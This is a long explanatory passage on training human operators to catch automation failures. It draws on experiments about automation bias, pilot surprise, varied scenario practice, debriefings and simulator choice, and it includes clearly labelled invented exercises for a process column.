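In a later experiment, participants practised with an aid that missed faults, one that misdiagnosed them, or one that did neither. A week later, they encountered both kinds of failure in a three-hour session. Those who had practised with missed faults relied very heavily on the aid when it misdiagnosed one. Every diagnosis it displayed during their training had been correct, so they may have learned that it sometimes misses faults but is right about those it finds. A plant that simulates only one kind of failure may likewise teach its operators to trust the system when it fails in other ways.

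The easiest failure to simulate is a complete breakdown, in which the software switches itself off and the operator takes over. This gives her practice in taking over but not in doubting the software, because software that has switched off can't give her wrong information. In another process-control experiment, an aid that suddenly gave wrong advice reduced the accuracy of people's diagnoses far more than one that suddenly disappeared. Training that simulates only breakdowns therefore leaves out wrong advice, the more dangerous failure.

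For the column, a designer might draw up a list like this one, which is invented:

| Function of the software | Simulated failure | Evidence that reveals it | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting faults | The level gauge sticks and the status line still reads "column normal" | More liquid flows in than out | Cut the feed |
| Diagnosing faults | The diagnostic panel recommends more heat for an overfull column | The record of both flows over the last hour | Reject the advice and look for the cause |
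| Carrying out actions | The screen shows the outlet valve as open, but the valve has jammed | The outflow does not rise | Cut the feed and send someone to the valve |
| Confirming recovery | "Fault cleared" appears while the column is still too full | The outflow has not yet removed the surplus | Stay in manual control |

The last two rows go beyond the evidence. In AutoCAMS, the aid also displayed a message after a successful repair, and participants were responsible for checking that the readings had returned to normal. The Berlin group never made this message false. It seems prudent to assume that doubt about alarms won't spread to such messages either.

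The experiments compared only two functions, so they don't show how finely a designer has to divide a system when choosing which failures to simulate. For example, they don't show whether someone who has seen the software miss a stuck gauge would look more carefully for a leak. Bahner and colleagues infer that their participants saw the alarm and the diagnosis as different kinds of function. The designer could therefore ask operators which parts of the software they would still trust after a given failure, because each of those parts needs its own simulated failure.

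### How far one early failure carries

In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) asked what happens when the aid works properly again after a failure. They gave 88 students a more autonomous version of the aid, which carried out the whole repair itself as soon as the student confirmed its diagnosis. They told all the students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and to always cross-check it.

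For half of them, the session began with a wrong diagnosis. Then the aid diagnosed either five or 20 faults correctly before it gave another wrong diagnosis. The other half went through the same sequence without the wrong diagnosis at the start. This is how many followed the wrong diagnosis at the end:

| Earlier experience | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
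| No earlier wrong diagnosis | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| One earlier wrong diagnosis | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

The difference between 9 and 2 is only just statistically significant. It would not have been if one more person in the bottom row had followed the wrong diagnosis. The two errors after 20 correct diagnoses might mean the lesson was starting to fade, or they might be due to chance.

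The earlier failure also came in the same session, at most about two hours before the final one, so it was more like a reminder at the start of a shift than a simulator course taken months before. The experiment shows that one failure can protect people for the next hour or two, but it didn't test whether the effect lasts for months.

After the early failure, the students' trust in the aid fell sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Throughout the session, they opened 97.4 percent of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, compared with 92 percent among students who had not seen a failure, and they did not take significantly longer to do so. This is close to the ideal result of an exercise, because the students came to trust a reliable aid again but kept checking it.

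The log of clicks showed that the failure still affected what the students did at the end of the session, but a questionnaire about trust would have shown little effect by then.

### Looking without seeing

An increase from 92 to 97.4 percent seems too small to explain why errors fell from nine to two. Opening a reading is only part of checking it, and some of the students who followed wrong advice had opened everything they needed.

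Manzey and colleagues first noticed this in an experiment with 56 students. Fourteen worked without an aid, and the other 42 used one of three aids that differed in how much of the repair they took over. After 18 correct diagnoses in a row, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. Thirteen of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the fault was not especially hard, and the wrong advice made students more likely to misdiagnose it.

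Eleven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading that contradicted it. According to the log, students who followed the diagnosis went through the readings at their usual pace, while those who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the diagnoses were correct, presumably because something did not fit.

In the experiment with 88 students, Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis. They then asked what the aid had diagnosed, which readings the student had checked, and how those readings related to each other. Of the 11 students who had followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four of them could not report correctly what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, which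 would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when it had been much lower. Only one student knew the readings contradicted the aid, but he had followed it anyway and could not clearly say why. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings.

Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". People keep opening the right readings because they were trained to, but they stop thinking about what the readings mean. The three students who misremembered the nitrogen flow may instead have read it correctly. They answered after accepting the diagnosis, so they may have reconstructed the number to fit their decision. The unchanged pace in the earlier experiment favours inattention as the explanation, although that experiment had different participants. Professionals may also look without seeing. Manzey and colleagues cite a 2007 simulator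 study in which airline pilots looked at the display that shows what the automation is doing but still made errors about it.

Neither a log of clicks nor an eye-tracker can therefore prove that someone has checked the system. The operator at the column could open both flow meters every half hour and tick a box without subtracting one reading from the other, so an exercise should test the comparison itself. The trainer can freeze the simulator after a decision, as Reichenbach and colleagues did, and ask for the readings and what they imply. Trainees could also say aloud, before they open a reading, what it should be if the diagnosis is right. A wrong number would then contradict what they had just said. The Berlin group did not test whether either exercise reduces errors, but both at least show the trainer when someone has not compared the readings.

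People also check more thoroughly when checks are shorter. In the experiment with 56 students, people carried out 97.6 percent of the necessary steps when two readings were enough to verify a diagnosis, and 93.1 percent when it took three or four. When they also had to adjust the system and watch how it responded, they carried out 91.1 percent. Students with the most autonomous aid did the least of this demanding checking, and mostly left out the adjustments. They were also the only ones who never had to make adjustments after ordering a repair. Supervisors of a fully autonomous system are in the same position, so exercises should give them extra practice in checks that require adjusting the system. Where a check consists only of subtracting one flow from another, the screen could display the difference.

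How quickly the automation acts may also matter. Students with the most autonomous aid took about 21 seconds to find a fault and order the repair, compared with about 28 seconds for the others, although all three aids displayed the same diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study by Lorenz and others, in which the most autonomous aid always paused for a fixed time before acting so that people could veto its decision. Participants with that aid spent more time cross-checking than those with a less autonomous one, and coped better after the aid broke down completely. Manzey and colleagues caution that differences in time pressure and strong practice effects make this result hard to interpret. But a fixed pause is easy to add wherever the process can tolerate one, and it can be tried safely in a simulator.

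### Can training prevent automation bias?

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the field, concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". It also says that simple practice does not overcome complacency. These conclusions may not rule out failure exercises, because Manzey also co-authored the 2010 paper by Reichenbach and colleagues, which proposed direct experience of failures as a possible countermeasure to both problems.

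Most of the apparent contradiction disappears if "prevented" means eliminated, because no Berlin experiment eliminated these errors. Two of the 11 students who had trained with unreported faults still missed the next one, and two of the 44 who had already seen a wrong diagnosis followed another. The experiments support the claim that seeing failures reduces such errors, at least for a while, and this is compatible with the review.

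The verdict on instructions fits the Berlin data well. Every student who worked with an aid received an explicit warning to check it, yet 80 percent of those who received only this warning missed the first unreported fault in Bahner and colleagues' experiment. In the experiment with 56 students, 18 of the 42 with an aid followed its wrong diagnosis. A memo telling plant operators about the software's limits is therefore likely to have little effect.

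The data also fit the remark about simple practice, if it means more ordinary practice. An operator who runs a column on a simulator whose software always works has no reason to check the software. The Berlin results are evidence only for practice that includes failures.

The review explains both complacency and automation bias largely through attention, which people withdraw from the automated task when other tasks compete for it. If that is right, seeing a failure can convince a supervisor that checking is worthwhile, but it can't free up attention for checking. She may keep opening the readings but stop taking them in, as some of the students did. Giving her fewer competing tasks might then help more than another exercise.

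These experiments also haven't shown that the method works for professionals. Experts do need help. Manzey and colleagues describe a study in which pilots using aids for dealing with ice on an aircraft made better decisions than they did without an aid when the advice was right, but worse ones when it was wrong. The harm was greater when the aid also recommended what to do, even though the pilots could feel from the aircraft's behaviour that the advice did not fit. But the people who became more careful after seeing failures were students who had known the system for a few days. An operator with ten years of experience may learn more from a simulated failure, because she understands what it would have led to, or less, because she weighs it against thousands of uneventful hours. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that their laboratory experiments allowed only a few hours for effects that build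 up over months and years in real work.

Designers should therefore expect failure exercises to make errors rarer but not eliminate them. Where a single missed check could cause a disaster, the process still needs an automatic stop, an independent alarm or some other safeguard that doesn't depend on one person's attention.

### Teaching too much distrust

Trainees who repeatedly see the automation fail may conclude that it is useless. In Bahner and colleagues' training, the aid failed to report two out of ten faults, which would be a terrible record for a real alarm system. Exercises have to exaggerate the failure rate because trainees can't sit through a thousand correct diagnoses to see one wrong one. But they may then expect the same rate in the control room unless the trainer tells them the real one.

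In the experiment with 56 students, those who worked without an aid ordered the right repair first time for about 91 percent of faults once they had some practice, while those with a correctly working aid reached nearly 100 percent. Suppose a plant's diagnostic panel is wrong once in 1,000 faults. An operator who ignored it and diagnosed all 1,000 faults herself, as accurately as the unaided students, would be wrong about 90 times. She would do far better to treat the panel's diagnosis as a suggestion and check it against two or three independent readings.

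The Berlin results give little sign that one failure produces lasting distrust. Trust recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses, and the extra checking added no measurable time. In the experiment with a week between training and test, the differences in trust that training had created disappeared during the test. Several failures in a row, or false alarms, might do more harm. Operators who have experienced false alarms may respond more slowly to real ones, so exercises with false alarms need particular care.

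Distrust can also lead people to interfere with a system that is working, as the Watchkeeper's crew did, so exercises need cases in which the trainee should leave the automation alone. If the trainer counts only the failures caught, a trainee can get a perfect score by rejecting everything. In an exercise with 20 diagnoses, two of them wrong, that trainee would catch both errors but also reject 18 correct diagnoses. The trainer has to record both the errors caught and the correct diagnoses rejected to distinguish critical checking from blanket rejection.

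### Practice that builds trust

A simulator can also make people less careful. Reichenbach and colleagues describe how this might happen. When the automation gives good advice, people trust it more and check it less. Nothing bad happens, which seems to confirm that the checks were unnecessary, so they check even less. A failure interrupts this cycle, and the researchers expected it to have a stronger effect than any single success.

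Their data support part of this account. Students who saw no early failure came to trust the aid more over the first three half-hour blocks, as it kept being right. But they did not check significantly less from block to block, and those who had seen 20 correct diagnoses were no more likely to follow the wrong one than those who had seen five. In the experiment with 56 students, people gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential but kept opening most of the essential ones, which is arguably just efficient. Over two hours, success changed how the students felt about the aid more than how they used it. Seven months of success could have a larger effect, particularly on someone who has never experienced a failure.

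The risk that operators will stop checking is greatest when a plant uses the simulator to introduce new software. The trainer wants operators to learn the screens, so every demonstration works and they only see the software succeed. The warned group in Bahner and colleagues' study had much the same training, in which the aid reported and correctly diagnosed ten faults, and 80 percent of the group missed the first fault that the aid did not report. Even an introductory course should therefore include a failure of each main function.

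A simulated failure can also backfire if nobody points it out. A trainee who accepts a wrong diagnosis without noticing will think the software was right again. Bahner and colleagues avoided this by comparing trainees' records with the actual faults after every unit. A trainer at the column can do the same by reviewing the session with the operator afterwards, showing her the two flow readings from the moment she accepted the diagnosis, and asking what she should have concluded from them.

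## Writing scenarios that trainees cannot predict

If the trainer announces that the level gauge will stick this morning, the operator at the column will compare the two flow meters and cut the feed, probably well enough to pass. On the October night, she had no warning and didn't compare the meters. Airline pilots can also respond badly to a failure that they would handle well if they expected it.

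### The same failure with and without warning

*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, describes an experiment that Casner, Geven and Williams published in 2013 with 18 active Boeing 747 pilots in a high-fidelity simulator. All 18 responded correctly to emergencies that unfolded as they had in training, but the pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies differed from the usual drill. According to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context*, the emergencies were a stall (a loss of lift when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle), a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots also responded more slowly when the event surprised them.

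Casner, Geven and Williams tested what the pilots had retained from their airlines' drills, so a perfect score on a familiar drill is weak evidence about a less familiar version. But the emergency was both unexpected and different from the one the pilots had practised, and either may explain why they failed.

In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) isolated the effect of surprise by keeping the failure the same. Twenty airline pilots first practised recovering from eight dangerous situations, four of them stalls, and repeated the last stall until they got it right. Minutes later, each pilot faced a stall they had not practised twice, once announced and once unannounced. Half the pilots faced the unannounced one first.

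To surprise the pilots, the researchers told them that the second half of the session would be about illusions of orientation, and asked them to fly to a landmark and start a climb there. Just before the landmark, they asked each pilot to rate his motion sickness on a scale mounted beside the throttle levers. While he was looking at the scale, a simulated tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds.

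| Step in the recovery | Announced stall | Unannounced stall |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic thrust control first | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lowered the nose before making other strong corrections | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Kept the nose down enough to avoid further stall warnings | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim to help hold the nose down | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Fourteen of the 20 pilots completed fewer of the steps in the unannounced stall than in the announced one, and none completed more. Surprise made them follow the procedure less well, but all of them still recovered without a dramatic loss of height. Many also missed steps in the announced stall. Landman and colleagues acknowledge that the practice was too short to make the pilots fully proficient, and that full proficiency might have protected them from the effect of surprise.

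Fear doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the pilots reported about as much anxiety in one stall as in the other. In *Managing Startle and Surprise in the Cockpit*, Landman (2019) explains it using frames. A frame is a person's stored knowledge of a kind of situation, including how it usually develops and what to do in it. The frame people are using shapes what they notice and how they interpret it. When something doesn't fit, they have to find another frame before they can choose the right response, which takes effort and time. One pilot in the stall experiment remarked that he had a different mental image of the task and "had to switch". When a trainer announces a stuck gauge, the trainee no longer has to find the new frame.

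This is surprise, which Landman distinguishes from startle, a quick defensive reaction to something sudden and threatening. Startle matters too, because a strong startle can impair thinking for up to 30 seconds, according to findings a researcher named Gillen cited in a talk reported by the Flight Safety Foundation. But adding a loud siren to an announced exercise makes it more startling without making it more surprising, since the trainee still knows what has failed.

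The best-known accident of this kind is the loss of Air France 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The probes that measure airspeed iced over, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew flew the aircraft into a stall and never recovered. According to Landman, investigators of this and other recent events found that surprise and startle can severely disrupt pilots' responses, and concluded that pilots need better preparation for unexpected situations. A single accident can't show whether less predictable training would have saved the aircraft.

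### Practice with varied failures

Landman and her colleagues published a better test of the remedy in 2018, which is also a chapter of her thesis. Twenty airline pilots practised for about half an hour on a simulated light twin-propeller aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them. Everyone flew 14 runs with the same three problems: an engine failure on take-off, an engine failure in flight and a rudder failure.

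Half the pilots had predictable practice, in which the researchers told them before each block of runs what would fail and how to respond. They then flew nearly the same run several times in a row. The other half knew only that something would fail, and learned what it had been after the first run of each pair. For this group, the researchers mixed the order of the problems and varied the moment of failure, the side of the aircraft it affected and the wind.

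The main test came in the same session. The right engine slowly lost more than half its power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots had practised with each problem separately, but they had never had to work out how to land with both. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four of the other eight in the predictable group lost control in the air. The difference in runway landings is very unlikely to be due to chance, even in groups this small.

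The pilots with varied practice had done worse during the practice itself, taking longer to identify what had failed. A trainer who compared the two programmes by the scores at the end of the morning could easily have kept the less effective one.

In another surprise test, the airspeed indicator slowly drifted away from the true speed, a fault unrelated to the practised problems. The two groups did not differ significantly on this test. The pilots seem to have learned how an aircraft behaves when its engines pull unevenly, rather than a general skill for handling surprises. As in the Berlin experiments, each kind of failure therefore seems to need its own exercises.

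A designer cannot tell from the experiment whether the missing announcements, the mixed order or the changing circumstances accounted for most of the difference in results, because the varied programme differed from the other in all these ways at once. The test also came soon after the practice, so the result might not hold after seven months.

Announced practice is still useful. All 18 pilots in the 2013 experiment handled the familiar emergencies correctly, so drills evidently teach the response. Landman and her colleagues do not settle when in training to introduce unpredictability. A cautious plan is to announce a failure the first few times, until the trainee can carry out the response, and give no warning after that.

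### How far practised skills carry over

The operator at the column may face a failure unlike any in her exercises. In *The effects of general mental ability and memory on adaptive transfer*, Frank and Kluge distinguish two kinds of skill transfer she might need. Temporal transfer is using a practised skill after a long time without it. Adaptive transfer is using practised skills to solve a new problem. Adaptive transfer requires people to know why the process behaves as it does, as well as what to do and how to do it.

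Frank and Kluge taught 33 engineering students to start up a simulated waste-water plant. Two weeks later, without a refresher, the students had to apply what they had learned to a new problem. Those with higher general mental ability did better. A good memory made no detectable difference, but with only 33 students, an effect could easily have gone unnoticed. Still, a trainer shouldn't assume that an operator who can recite the procedure can also adapt it, and can only find out by giving her a problem she hasn't practised.

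Knowledge of the system also seems to help professionals. Man4Gen was a European project on airline crews who suddenly have to switch from monitoring to making decisions. Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop ran a study alongside the project, *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures* (2014), on the Airbus A330's fuel system. This system normally works almost without the crew, so it is closer to a fully autonomous system than most of what pilots handle.

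Ten crews flew a simulated Atlantic crossing, knowing before departure that one of the two fuel-management computers was out of service. During the flight, automatic fuel management failed completely, which masked a leak of 1.5 kilograms a second somewhere in the tanks and pipes. A harmless hydraulic fault served as a distraction. The crews had to find the leak by reasoning about quantities they normally left to the software.

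Mohrmann and colleagues found that crews varied in how they dealt with the automation, and that this variation was associated with how well they managed the flight. They concluded that better knowledge of the system and its diagnostic procedures, along with a suitable level of trust, could improve performance considerably. They observed crews without training them or using a control group, so the study can't show that teaching the same knowledge to the weaker crews would have helped. Their findings are still a good reason to spend part of a simulator day on how the software and the process work.

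Some trainers have tried to teach people how to respond to surprise itself, which would help with any failure. Landman gave a short checklist to 12 of 24 pilots, who had to actively relax for a moment, call out the basic flight readings, outline the problem and form a plan. These pilots planned better than the others later in the emergency but did worse in the first moments, because they tended to start the checklist too early. Such a checklist therefore suits only failures that leave time to investigate. Such a method also takes practice. An airline taught its pilots a similar one, which began with slowly turning the head from the side window across the instruments, but very few used it in the simulator exercise that followed.

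### How to write a scenario

A designer first chooses a failure from the list of those people must be able to handle, then writes one sentence stating what the trainee has to notice or decide. A trainer can build a run around "She notices from the two flow meters that the liquid is rising, although the status line shows no fault", whereas "The gauge sticks" only describes an event. Over a year, the chosen failures should include both likely ones and rare ones that nobody has rehearsed.

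Next, the designer should hide the start of the failure by beginning the run in normal operation, well before anything fails, and letting the symptoms grow as they would in the plant. Landman (2023) compared pilots who brought an aircraft into a stall themselves with pilots who took over from a paused simulator after the stall had begun. In a later surprise test, the first group made less violent corrections. They were also somewhat better at recognising the signs of a stall, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

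The trainee should have other work to do in the meantime, as she would on a real shift. The trainer also must not give the failure away, for instance by leaning towards the screen just before it starts. Landman and colleagues misled people about the purpose of a session, but this is hard to repeat with the same operators every spring and will make them trust the trainer less. It is enough to tell them truthfully that one thing, several things or nothing may fail.

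The cause and timing of the failure should change from run to run. Different causes should produce the same first symptom, so that the trainee has to diagnose the failure rather than recognise the exercise. Several versions are also necessary because trainees talk to each other about the exercises. Mohrmann and colleagues fitted all ten crews into one week to limit what later crews might hear from earlier ones, but a plant that trains its operators over several months can't do that.

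Some runs should contain no failure. If every run contains one, the trainee only has to identify it, whereas on a night shift she first has to work out whether anything has failed. This advice rests on reasoning rather than direct evidence, since even the pilots with varied practice knew that each practice run contained a malfunction. It is also expensive, because an uneventful hour in the simulator costs as much as any other. A cheaper substitute is to vary the quiet period before the failure, so that the trainee cannot predict when it will come.

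At least one run should make intervening the wrong choice, as it was for the Watchkeeper's crew. Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World, Part 2* notes that pilots in a simulator quickly interpret the slightest oddity during take-off as an engine failure, although many other things can go wrong in a real one. Crews often misread real take-offs too. Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World* describes an analysis by Boeing engineers of 69 abandoned take-offs, in which the crew had misinterpreted the cause 53.8 percent of the time. These cases came from an official study of aircraft that ran off the end of the runway, so the share among all abandoned take-offs may be lower.

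Before anyone enters the simulator, the designer defines success in terms the simulator can record. Landman and colleagues, for example, required pilots to respond to a stall warning within two seconds. The criterion should come from the real process. In Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck*, a pilot recalls stall exercises so predictable that every airline pilot could do them well, though he never thought anyone believed this was how to recover from a real stall. The designer should also ask an experienced operator to try the run. Mohrmann and colleagues developed their fuel-leak scenario with A330 crews and system experts, and made the leak large enough for crews to notice but small enough to leave them fuel to reach several airfields.

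After a run, the trainer can check whether it was as unpredictable as intended by asking operators how surprised they were. Landman and colleagues had their pilots rate their surprise from 0 to 10, and the average was 8.4 for the unannounced stall and 1.4 for the announced one. If operators keep giving ratings as low as 2, the scenario needs rewriting, however well they performed.

### What a debriefing can achieve

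The last step is a debriefing, or after-action review, in which the trainee goes back over what she did and why. *After-Action Reviews and Long-Term Performance* (Muñoz, Cortéz and colleagues, 2020) cites a meta-analysis in which such reviews improved performance by 25 percent compared with control groups. Most of this research, however, measured people soon after training. Muñoz and colleagues tested whether reviews also slow the loss of skill.

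In one study, 84 students trained on a computer simulation of escaping from a burning office building. After each practice session, half the students spent ten minutes reviewing it in pairs. They answered six questions about what they had meant to achieve, what had happened, which of their actions had helped or hindered, and what they would aim for and do next time. The others read unrelated texts. About 12 weeks later, everyone returned for four more sessions, set in a simulated burning hotel.

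The students who had reviewed their performance lost slightly more skill over the 12 weeks and then recovered it slightly faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. The group was probably large enough to detect a medium-sized benefit but may have been too small to detect a slight one. Muñoz and colleagues mention an earlier trial in which anaesthetists who had a review improved their scores by 3.5 percent six to nine months later, while a control group's scores stayed the same.

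A plant should therefore hold debriefings for what people learn on the day, but shouldn't use them as a reason to space its exercises further apart. In the fire experiment, the assistant running the review only made sure that the students answered every question in time, so the result doesn't show what a trainer could add by going through the recorded readings with the operator.

### One scenario, rewritten

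Both the following exercise for the column and its numbers are invented. Normally, 100 litres a minute flow in and 100 flow out. The column can hold 1,200 litres more than normal before the pressure reaches its limit.

In the predictable version, the trainer tells the operator at minute 0 that the level gauge will stick at minute 5 and that she should cut the feed when it does. At minute 5, the gauge sticks and the outflow drops to 60 litres a minute. At minute 6, the operator reads both meters and cuts the feed. At minute 8, the trainer stops the simulator and records a pass. The operator has practised closing a valve, but she did not have to notice or diagnose anything, and she never handed the column back to the software.

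In the rewritten version, the trainer says only that this is a night shift and that anything or nothing may happen.

| Minute | What happens | Surplus liquid | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | She takes over a normal column and has to write a production report by minute 50 | 0 litres | Read both meters and decide when to check again |
| 12 | Both flows dip to 80 litres a minute for three minutes while the software changes feed tanks | 0 litres | Leave the column alone |
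| 25 | The outlet partly blocks, the gauge sticks and the outflow falls to 60 litres a minute, but the status line still reads "column normal" | 0 litres | Find the difference at her next check |
| 30 | A colleague phones to ask for yesterday's figures | 200 litres | Put him off if a check is due |
| 35 | The software adjusts the heat, which masks the first symptoms | 400 litres | Compare the flows and confirm the result at the tank that receives the outflow |
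| 40 | The diagnostic panel recommends more heat | 600 litres | Reject the advice |
| 45 | Nothing new | 800 litres | Have cut the feed by now |
| 55 | The pressure reaches its limit and the software switches itself off, if she has not acted | 1,200 litres | Take over by hand, although the run counts as a failure |

The surplus grows by 40 litres a minute, so the operator has 30 minutes from the start of the failure to the pressure limit. The designer sets the deadline at 20 minutes to leave a margin. If the operator cuts the feed at minute 45 and the outlet still passes 60 litres a minute, the surplus takes a little over 13 minutes to drain. The run continues until minute 65 so that the operator also has to decide when the column is ready to return to software control.

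Before the run, the trainer writes down what the trainee must do to pass. She must leave the column alone at minute 12, cut the feed by minute 45, name the readings that led her to do so, and keep the software from restarting the feed until the surplus has drained and somebody has cleared the outlet.

The plant also needs versions that look alike at first:

| Version | What is wrong | Starts at | Correct response |
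|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked outlet | The outflow really falls to 60 litres a minute and the gauge sticks | Minute 25 | Cut the feed by minute 45 |
| Faulty meter | The outflow meter shows 60, but the receiving tank still fills at 100 litres a minute | Minute 10 | Keep the column running and report the meter |
| Feed valve stuck open | The inflow rises to 140 litres a minute and the gauge sticks | Minute 18 | Close the separate shut-off valve by minute 38 |
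| Quiet shift | Nothing | Never | Keep checking and leave the column alone |

An operator who has learned from the first version to cut the feed when the outflow is low will shut down a column that is working normally in the second. In the debriefing, she will see from the level of the receiving tank that the outlet was clear.

The three hours for diagnosis and decisions each spring are enough for two of these runs and their debriefings, so an operator needs two years to meet all four versions. The plant can give different versions to different operators in the same week, so that what they tell each other will be a poor guide to the next run.

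## Choosing where to practise

The operator at the column can also practise outside the simulator. The plant could let her run the real column by hand now and then, or show a fake fault on her screens during an ordinary shift. A fake fault would catch her as unprepared as the stuck gauge did, which is hard to achieve in a simulator because she expects faults there. But mistakes on the real column have real consequences, and some failures are too dangerous to stage on it.

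### How realistic a simulator has to be

According to Bainbridge, operators need a high-fidelity simulator to learn fast, exact reactions. Suppose a real column responds to a valve after 40 seconds and the simulated one after 10. An operator trained on the simulator will expect a response after 10 seconds. When she sees none on the real column, she will open the valve further, and the level will overshoot once both adjustments take effect.

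Trainees can practise diagnosis with still pictures if the fault shows on a steady panel, but they need a moving model if it shows only in changes over time. The valves can be drawings on a desktop computer. The Berlin group's simulated spacecraft was a moving model of this kind. Bainbridge warns, however, that practice in recognising faults doesn't prepare people for unknown ones or teach them which correction to choose. She thinks a very primitive simulator is enough for a newcomer who only has to learn the basic behaviour of a process.

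A simulator can therefore be realistic in one respect and crude in another. *On the Use of Simulators to Gather Human Performance Data* (de Abreu, Maturana and Martins, 2023) describes four types that the International Atomic Energy Agency distinguishes for nuclear plants. A full-scope simulator combines a detailed model of the plant with a replica of the control room. A compact simulator keeps the detailed model but replaces the consoles with touchscreens or a mouse. A part-task simulator covers a single job, such as starting a diesel generator, and may represent it more accurately than a full-scope one. A basic-principle simulator only illustrates how the process works. For the column, a compact simulator would suit the three hours on diagnosis and decisions, and a part-task simulator the hour on the valves.

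The replica accounts for much of the price of a full-scope simulator because it needs its own rooms and equipment. The owner also pays for software, staff, maintenance and insurance, though de Abreu and colleagues note that some centres recover part of this by selling courses. A plant can buy these courses instead of building a simulator. *Durch Auffrischung zum Kompetenzerhalt!* (Vogel, Gabriel and Kluge, 2025), a German report on maintaining skills in the chemical industry, reviews refresher courses and reports that external providers charged about 800 dollars per training unit.

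Trainees know that nothing in a simulator will explode, however much the plant spends on it, and de Abreu and colleagues point out that people might respond differently in real danger. Still, of the three settings, only a simulator lets an operator safely make the worst mistake and see what happens.

### When the simulator fails differently from the real system

A simulator can look exactly like the control room and still teach the wrong lesson if its failures differ from the real ones. Engineers can read the rules in conventional control software and work out what it will do when a gauge sticks, though they may overlook some cases. A learned system, such as software that recognises roads in camera images, gets its behaviour from examples instead of written rules, so its engineers can't work out in the same way which images it will misjudge or what it will do when that happens.

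A scenario writer simulating the driverless van that mistakes floodwater for dry road might make it slow down and report low confidence before it reaches the water, because a human driver would hesitate there. The real van might report high confidence and keep its speed. If so, a supervisor who practised with the simulation would have learned to wait for a warning that won't come. This could be worse than having no practice with floods, since people in the Berlin experiments who had practised with one kind of failure relied heavily on the aid when it failed in another way.

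The company can reduce the problem by running the van's real software in the simulator on recorded or altered camera images, so that it makes its own mistakes. Near misses on the road are a good source of images. The company should repeat the tests for each new version of the software, because retraining can remove old failures and introduce new ones. This advice is based on how learned systems work, but no training experiment described here has tested it. This method also reproduces only the failures that somebody has found, so supervisors still need general strategies such as comparing the camera view with the map.

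### A refresher in virtual reality

With a virtual-reality headset, trainees can practise in a plant without anyone building a replica. Vogel and colleagues tested a virtual-reality refresher with second-year apprentice chemical technicians at the German company Merck. The apprentices worked in a virtual copy of three floors of a real plant. In one emergency, they had two minutes to stop an overheated container from exploding.

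All the apprentices took the initial course in March 2023. In April, one group repeated the part with the emergencies while the other group did nothing. The researchers tested both groups in early May, about six weeks after the course, and analysed the results of 24 people:

| Result in the test | 11 with the refresher | 13 without |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to resolve the emergency | 16 seconds | 38 seconds |
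| Average time for the whole emergency unit | 606 seconds | 980 seconds |
| Average errors in that unit | 0.27 | 0.92 |

The 22 seconds saved in the emergency are statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which counts only a difference in the predicted direction. Times in the group without a refresher also varied widely, so a few very slow apprentices may account for much of the gap. The shorter time for the whole unit is much less likely to be due to chance. The refresher did not significantly affect results on a knowledge test or the apprentices' awareness of rare situations. *What should I do now?* (Vogel, Conein and colleagues, 2025), a journal article on the same experiment, also mentions fewer errors, but in the German report's analysis the groups did not differ significantly in how their errors changed.

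The apprentices faced the same emergency in the test as in the refresher, so the experiment can't show that they would cope better with a different one. It is modest evidence that rehearsing a response makes it faster, which is what someone with two minutes needs. The other group had no refresher, so pictures of the same steps might have worked as well as the headset. Virtual reality also took a lot of staff time, because at least three people supervised each session of up to four apprentices.

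Crews may not need a computer to practise decisions and teamwork. In a second study, at the chemical company Covestro, Vogel and colleagues gave 45 employees a box of cards and games for three half-hour sessions during their shifts. In the last session, each group decided what a fictional technician should do in a story that was based on a real incident and had three possible endings. Developing the box took four full-day and nine half-day meetings, but crews can now use it without a trainer. The demands of shift work ruled out a control group, so the study can't show how much the employees would have remembered without the box.

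### Spells of manual work

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that is impractical. Controlling the real process by hand has a combination of benefits that no simulator offers. An operator who runs a process column by hand for half an hour practises on its actual responses and learns what state it is in during that shift. She also has to hand control back to the software and check that it has taken over.

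Some operators may welcome running the process by hand. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual. She points out that skilled operators know they can take over if needed, whereas people who only watch have a boring job with heavy responsibility and no chance to acquire the skills it demands.

But in a manual spell, the operator takes over a healthy column at a convenient moment, so she has no failure to diagnose. Manual spells therefore mostly maintain handling, the skill that held up best among the airline pilots Casner and colleagues studied. The Polish doctors also kept doing some colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate still fell, which is a weak reason to doubt that manual work alone keeps people searching. The operator can get more from a spell if she also turns off the diagnostic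 panel and, before each adjustment, says what she expects the column to do.

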